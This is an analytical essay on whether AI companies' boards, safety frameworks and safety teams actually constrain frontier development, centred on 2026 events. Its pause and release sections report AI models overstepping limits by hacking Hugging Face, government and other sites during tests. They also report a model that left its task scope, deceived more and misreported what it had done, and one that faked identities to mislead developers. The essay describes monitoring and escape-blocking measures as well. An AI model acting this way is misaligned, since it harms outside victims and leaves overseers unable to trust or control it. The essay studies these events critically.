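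Employees affected the result more than the charters did. Google's staff got a council dissolved because of one member, and OpenAI's staff got a chief executive reinstated after the board dismissed him. A board that wants to overrule management therefore needs the staff to understand its reasons, and a confidential committee has trouble explaining them. Axon's advisers, who had no legal power, temporarily stopped a project because they could explain themselves to the public. Kolter's committee has far more authority, but outsiders learned how it had used that authority only because Musk sued.

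No AI company's board has the backing that federal money gives medical research committees, because AI companies get their money from investors and customers. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* called in March 2026 for an independent layer of oversight between the companies and the state, but companies could ignore its rulings unless someone outside them could punish them for it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware come closest to filling that role, but they have it at OpenAI only because OpenAI began as a charity, which Anthropic never was.

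Kolter testified that the company did not push back, which could equally mean that managers respect the committee or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. Stronger evidence of a board's power would be a decision that blocked something managers badly wanted and still held. OpenAI's board tried to overrule managers once, in 2023, and its decision did not hold. Anthropic's trust has not publicly tried to do so.

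## Whether safety groups have stopped or delayed models

Boards rarely vote on individual models. Safety staff test each model, and executives decide how to respond to the results, usually under a written safety framework. In 2026 these decisions included a cancelled release, several pauses in training and a postponed pretraining run. These decisions give more evidence of constraint than the few times a board has opposed its company.

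### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Staff try to draw out the model's abilities as thoroughly as a determined attacker would, because a less thorough test makes a model look safer than it is. Until October 2024, Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It then began to require an argument that a model was far enough below the threshold, partly because its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one.

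For models above this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain safeguards that include filters on requests and answers, controls on which trusted users are exempt from the filters, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters.

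Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months with some parts removed. After colleagues criticise the draft, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release should go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision to proceed depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create.

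The safety staff make recommendations to two executives, who decide. The staff have some protection against being ignored because at least 200 employees must see the complete report, employees can report policy breaches anonymously, and the trust can ask for an outside review.

### Whether the companies must stop

A safety framework can make a company build safeguards sooner without ever making it stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made different promises about the harder case of a model that crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready.

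OpenAI's promise is the strictest on paper. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A group of senior safety staff makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. The framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards.

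According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. It required the strictest security for work on Astra and kept many training and testing jobs paused until staff could move them to better-protected systems. Jobs that already met the new requirements continued. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September. The August finding was preliminary, so the promise to halt may never have formally applied, but OpenAI decides when a preliminary finding becomes final.

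Google DeepMind's firmest condition applies to external release. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, which is a written argument that its risks are acceptable. A governance body in the company must accept the safety case before the model is released externally. For the development stage, the framework recommends levels of protection against theft, which is a weaker commitment than promising to stop training.

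Anthropic must delay development and release in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
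- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then match their precautions and delay until it does.

Neither duty applies if rivals are close and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic reasons that stopping alone would achieve little in that situation. But that is also the race that worries most critics, and it resembles the one Amodei describes, in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In every other case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

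### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

| Version | Anthropic's position on stopping |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training of more powerful models if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but with more freedom over tests and controls |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in cases that depend on what competitors do |
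| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, with a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

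Anthropic kept this commitment in 2024 but loosened the rules around it. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards, but instead led to more investigation. Anthropic also disclosed small lapses in following the first version of the rules. It said that one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

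In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard just as it came due, in the same month that it first put the matching safeguards into effect. The standard already did not require the company to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change also excluded those acting on their own. Anthropic's reasoning, which may be correct, was that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to trick a publicly available model than to steal one.

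Version 3.0 removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations by itself. It argued mainly that slowing down alone would let less careful developers take the lead, though it conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also thought fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

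Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that every company's safety commitments were worthless. He also asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

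The employee is right about the text, but a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it becomes burdensome is a weak constraint. Anthropic also gave up the promise just as it was becoming likely to matter. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before publishing the new policy, it announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold then in force for AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult. There is no sign that Anthropic rewrote the policy to escape a particular pause, and it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold.

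### The AI-research threshold

Anthropic rewrote this threshold twice between April and July 2026. A model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating the research.

The second test requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together equal a ninefold increase in computing. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, equal to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration. The July revision added that steady progress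 does not count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on observations of current models. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that capability on well-specified tasks at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, which includes values well short of a doubling, so Anthropic had to make a judgement.

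Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. It requires an outside review if the company removes important information from a published Risk Report. Anthropic also plans, at this threshold, to run ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, and test models systematically for misaligned behaviour. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer at this point should be able to argue strongly that even teams backed by the most capable states could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what its rivals do. The 2024 and 2025 versions required safeguards at a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic promised not to train without them.

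### The attack on Hugging Face

By the time Anthropic met its threshold, models had already attacked real targets during testing. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in afterwards, thought the agents were trying to get a high score on the test and did not have a longer-term scheme.

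Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that month during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after finding evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

OpenAI had a safety framework, safety staff and a monitoring system before the attack. But it focused monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, such as internal coding agents and the largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The framework did not close this gap, because most of the safeguards it required took effect at release or large-scale internal use, and these models were still in testing. OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks only after other tests had led to real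 break-ins.

Outsiders learned of more incidents in September. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) lists breaches of an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, and a leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

### The training pauses

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows pretraining, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models and gathered evidence that they behaved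 as intended. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

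Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had been moving product engineers to security since April, about 150 in all.

Almost any company, with or without alignment researchers, would shut down part of its software if that software had just broken into another company. The safety groups therefore probably had more effect on the length of the pauses and the conditions for restarting than on the decision to pause. A security team could have approved a restart once it had repaired the test environment, but OpenAI also required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

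OpenAI may also have had other motives. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped taking new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription. Slower development would free some capacity for paying users. This could help explain why Altman was then considering a wider slowdown, and perhaps another halt in training later that month. It fits the August pause less well, because the shortage was caused by heavy use of Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released in August.

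Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the July letter in which employees of frontier companies asked for a way to slow development. A commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher called the pauses a possible success for the letter, but suggested that companies act before an incident next time. The incidents had also prompted the letter, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

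OpenAI paused work on Astra but always intended to release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause possibly the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it had dropped the release. According to the Cyprus Mail, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had missed the company's standards because it did not reliably stay within the scope of its task and its permissions, and did not describe its work to users well enough. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had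 done.

The update did reduce what Jain called laziness, the tendency to give up on a task too easily. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and having it persist through obstacles. A model that persists may finish a task by using a password or server nobody told it to use, while one that stops to ask is safer but less useful, which customers notice.

OpenAI's own staff ran the tests and judged the results. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but gave no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short. She does not mention the Safety and Security Committee in her quoted remarks, and the decision may not have needed its vote.

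According to Jackson, the company kept the base model, the product of pretraining, for later versions of GPT-6 and said it would work on the failings. It therefore lost a launch and some of the training done after pretraining, but kept the most expensive part of the work.

This is the best evidence of constraint from 2026. OpenAI planned a release, its safety tests led to an objection, and the company changed the plan at an awkward moment. Cancelling also made commercial sense, because people who give an agent long tasks need to believe its account of what it did, and a model that misreports its work is defective. Altman had called for a slower pace earlier that month, so releasing a more deceptive model would have embarrassed him. OpenAI might have postponed the update for these reasons alone, although companies often release products with known faults and correct them later.

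OpenAI applied its standard to the new version but kept the existing model, GPT-6 Astra, on the market. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. The model invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

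### Anthropic's measures in November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced three measures, the first of which was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

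According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that train and run models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The company set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

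Readers of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks on their later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the pause if it were only a cover. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the work begin.

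The best evidence for the delay, given in the same essay, is Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, which had already disclosed that the company had recently postponed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move the date. The disclosure came two weeks before the company said it had met its AI-research threshold, so that announcement cannot have triggered the delay, though the same evidence may have influenced both. Nothing in the written policy clearly required the delay, and Amodei presented it as the company's own choice.

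It is harder to judge whether Anthropic would have waited without its safety staff. A purely commercial company might also accept a short delay to protect its model weights from theft, since they are its most valuable property. Moving more than 100 people from other work is harder to explain commercially, since Anthropic's income depends on better models. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

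The second measure is a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for alignment, security and safety work. Amodei calls this an experiment. Anthropic decides which kind of research a project counts as, and the two can overlap. A better way of testing code, for example, helps with both. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Amodei does not say who will check that Anthropic observes the wait, or whether anyone will publish a record of which jobs used the model. Anthropic would probably not have adopted this restriction without people worried about recursive self-improvement, because it has no obvious commercial benefit beyond reputation.

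The third is a hold on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The hold therefore cost Anthropic nothing on its newest products, and its eventual cost depends on how long finished models have to wait. The earlier four-month delay of the Mythos-class models probably cost Anthropic more than the six weeks will.

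Amodei promised to stop if safe AI proved impossible, but Mowshowitz is not reassured because he sees no explanation of why the company would recognise that point or act on it. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Altman and Brockman set no numerical threshold or timetable and named nobody to enforce the limits.

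### How much time the delays bought

METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of software task an AI model can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, six weeks of progress lengthens the tasks models can do by about 30%, for example from 10 hours to 13. By this measure Anthropic gave up a good deal of progress by delaying six weeks, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

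The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a very different figure. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. At METR's rate, three days of progress increases the length of tasks AI can complete by about 2%.

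The figures differ mainly because the first assumes that all progress stops for six weeks, while Anthropic postponed only one stage of one model. Its researchers can still improve the later training of existing models, look for better algorithms and use AI to help with both. Pretraining will benefit from what they learn before it begins in January. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how the group's forecasts depend on "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Starting pretraining later temporarily holds back part of that total while the rest keeps growing.

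The 30% is better read as a rough upper limit on what Anthropic gave up at current rates. The two to three days are an estimate of how much time the world gained, based on a model with many uncertain assumptions. The real gain could be smaller if a competitor reaches the same capabilities first. It could also be larger, because six weeks of security and alignment work may make the next model safer even if it arrives almost as soon, a benefit neither figure includes.

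The 14-day wait may do more than the longer postponement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its estimates are not independent of Lifland's.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
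| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A 14-day wait can delay a distant milestone by more than 14 days because it applies again to each new model, and each model starts helping with research later. The effect is still limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock do not think Amodei's proposals would give safety researchers the extra year or two he hopes for, even with the 60-to-90-day wait he wants the law to require. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China.

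These estimates also assume that companies keep the wait in place while AI takes over more and more of the research. Companies would be most tempted to skip it then, because each new model would speed up the work by more than the last.

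## Whether safety groups keep their staff, computing power and freedom to speak

If a company skipped a promised waiting period, its own staff would be the most likely to notice. They can object effectively only if they still have their jobs, enough computing power to run their own tests, and permission to talk about what they find. The fullest public record of whether staff have these things concerns OpenAI, and much of it comes from people who left on bad terms.

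### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years and said that existing methods such as RLHF would not be enough, because they depend on people being able to supervise the model. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

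OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation. One said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Some readers took it to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have in that period.

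These readings differ greatly for a fast-growing company. The table uses an imaginary company that has 100 units of computing power in the year it makes the promise. That amount doubles each year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years.

| Reading of the promise | Units in the first year | Units over four years | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything, including later purchases | 20 | 300 | 20% |
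| 20% of the original amount each year | 20 | 80 | about 5% |
| 5% of the original amount each year | 5 | 20 | about 1.3% |
| 1.5% of the original amount for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1.5 | 20 | about 1.3% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the first reading, which is the most favourable to the team. Under any of the others, the team's share of the company's computing power would have been small by the fourth year unless OpenAI added to the team's allocation or held most of it back until then.

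Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker report that the team had received about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

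On the most lenient reading, 1–2% in the first year would have kept the promise. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI had also written that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count work done elsewhere in the company. But a promise that allowed almost nothing in the first three years was of little use to the researchers, who had been told their team was the company's main research bet on the problem.

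The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Their account fits what Leike wrote under his own name, but it does not include how often OpenAI refused similar requests from teams working on capabilities. That comparison would be useful because computing power is scarce for every research team at an AI company. Five sources said the shortage became worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after that attempt, and without him the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power.

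In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. The shortage held back its more ambitious ideas, according to one of Kahn's sources.

In mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving OpenAI. On 17 May, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into security, monitoring, preparedness and the effects of AI on society, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*. OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people, which it described as "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging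 safety talent*.

Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They favoured rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building over theoretical work on making future models safe. This differed from the plan OpenAI had announced ten months earlier, though it is a reasonable position about research, and many alignment researchers also prefer to work on real models. Altman and Brockman did not explain what had happened to the 20%.

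Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that the departures were themselves a warning. He reasoned that OpenAI had the best models to study and a great deal of money, so people who feared AI would leave only if the company had given up on safety. He rejected the idea that the team had become obsolete, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on capabilities.

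Salib's argument depends on the two being unable to do the same work elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to lead similar research, and Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. Office politics probably contributed to the departures too. Transformer noted that Leike and three other safety-minded employees who had left by May appeared not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. The case is good evidence that OpenAI gave the team much less than the public had reason to expect, and that a team's budget can depend on the standing of one executive. It is weaker evidence that the company had stopped caring about the risks.

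### Teams dissolved, cut or merged

Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta had already cut ethics and responsible-AI teams before OpenAI closed Superalignment, and OpenAI has closed two more since.

| Date | Team | What happened | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Google's Ethical AI team | One leader, Timnit Gebru, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google dismissed the other, Margaret Mitchell | Gebru had resigned, which she denied. Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company |
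| November 2022 | Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team | Twitter dismissed nearly all of the team while cutting about half its staff | The company was losing more than $4 million a day, according to its new owner, Elon Musk |
| March 2023 | Microsoft's ethics and society team | Microsoft closed it, having already cut it from about 30 people to seven | Other teams would continue the company's work on responsible AI |
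| November 2023 | Meta's Responsible AI team | Meta moved most of the staff to its generative AI products | Staff would be closer to product development |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | OpenAI reassigned about 25 people | "Integrating the group more deeply" |
| October 2024 | OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | Its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned, and OpenAI divided the staff among other teams | OpenAI supported Brundage's move to independent research |
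| Early 2026 | OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | OpenAI moved all seven people to other teams | Routine reorganisation |

Meta and OpenAI mostly moved people instead of dismissing them. Rohin Shah argues that companies need people to put obvious safeguards into products, which gives some support to this policy, because researchers can do that more easily inside a product team than in a separate group. But it leaves nobody whose job is to ask for computing power for safety research or to follow a project for several years. When Brundage left, he was arranging for some of his team's projects to go to Mission Alignment, the new team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed that team too and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Any projects transferred there would have had to move again in less than two years.

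A list of closed teams can mislead, because a company may close one small team and keep most of its specialists, as Microsoft did. According to a recording obtained by Platformer, a Microsoft vice president told the ethics and society team in October 2022 that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft closed the team five months later. In May 2023 the company said that nearly 350 of its employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. The seven people it cut had helped designers apply the company's principles to particular products, which is different work from writing the principles. The headcounts are not enough to tell whether anyone else took over the work with designers.

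The table also leaves out teams that companies created or enlarged, so it is better evidence that ethics and safety teams are easy to reorganise than that companies now have fewer safety staff.

### What ethics staff told researchers

Interview studies help explain why these teams are so easy to move. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed people in Silicon Valley whom they called "ethics owners". In companies, a project's owner is responsible for it across several departments but may not have authority over them. They found that ethics owners had to work within three assumptions common in the industry: that talented engineers are the best judges of their own work, that social problems have technical solutions, and that a company cannot do what the market will not reward. Ethics owners therefore tended to produce checklists, training and review procedures, which other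 staff could accept, and had difficulty with proposals that would reduce the company's sales.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many described work that started only after bad publicity or other outside pressure. They also said their companies measured performance in ways that gave them little credit for preventing harm. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author, went on to lead the Twitter team that Musk cut in 2022.

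The most detailed account of incentives comes from Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, who interviewed 25 technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. Their companies had policies on AI ethics, but these often had little connection with what product teams did. The interviewees met three main obstacles:

- Product teams were working towards a launch date, and an ethics review could only delay it.
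- Companies rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets, and few ethical improvements can be expressed as a number.
- Frequent reorganisations separated ethics staff from the colleagues who trusted them and knew how a product worked.

The third obstacle, reorganisation, matters a lot for people with no formal authority. They depend on persuading colleagues, and a reorganisation can undo years of that work in a day. Ali and colleagues concluded that people took a personal risk when they raised a problem, and that the risk was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds.

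These studies had small samples, and people whose proposals often fail may be more willing to be interviewed about it. Most of the interviewees worked on matters such as bias and privacy in ordinary products, where managers may see less at stake than in a frontier model with dangerous abilities. None of the studies measured how often an objection changed a product. But their findings agree with Kahn's account of Superalignment, which had prestige, a famous leader and a public promise, and still had to ask managers every quarter for the resources it needed.

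### What it costs to speak

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, according to Kahn. Those who refused would lose shares they had already earned, and OpenAI could take back the shares of those who signed if they later criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, said he gave up his shares so that he could speak.

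After Vox reported the terms, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would correct the agreements. The threat of losing shares may have worked without being carried out, since a former employee who kept quiet gave the company no reason to act. The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

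Restrictions on publishing caused a milder disagreement. Brundage had helped write several of OpenAI's policies on what its staff could publish, and he thought some limits were reasonable, but when he resigned he said the limits had become too much for him. He also told colleagues that people nearly always overestimate the downsides of raising a concern. His view carries some weight because he had raised many concerns in his six years there.

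### The dismissals of October 2026

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on it, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner has said he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

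Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face and were working to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, which examined the attack from outside. Wang had helped run OpenAI's programme of safety cases. All three had recently expressed alarm in public about AI development. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

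They gave their side in a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies. In the letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, described a different situation for each of them:

- Korbak had followed OpenAI's policies as they stood while dealing with METR. The investigation had no precedent, and the company was writing its rules as the work went along.
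- Balesni had been asking other companies to agree on limits that would keep models easy to monitor. He had coordinated this with board members and executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

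The three also denied leaking to the news site The Information for an article about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They had heard a rumour about a shared board memo, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody gave details or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni said managers told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets and denied it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

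OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that an internal investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a breach of trust beyond the events described in the letter. They said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They declined to give details because the company normally keeps employment matters private. They agreed with the letter that companies should preserve monitoring, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

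OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing the relevant ones. A dated copy of the rules from that summer would help a lot in judging who is right about Korbak and Balesni, especially if read with their messages to METR and to their managers. It would help less with Wang, whose case, by her own account, concerned an email inbox and had nothing to do with outside organisations.

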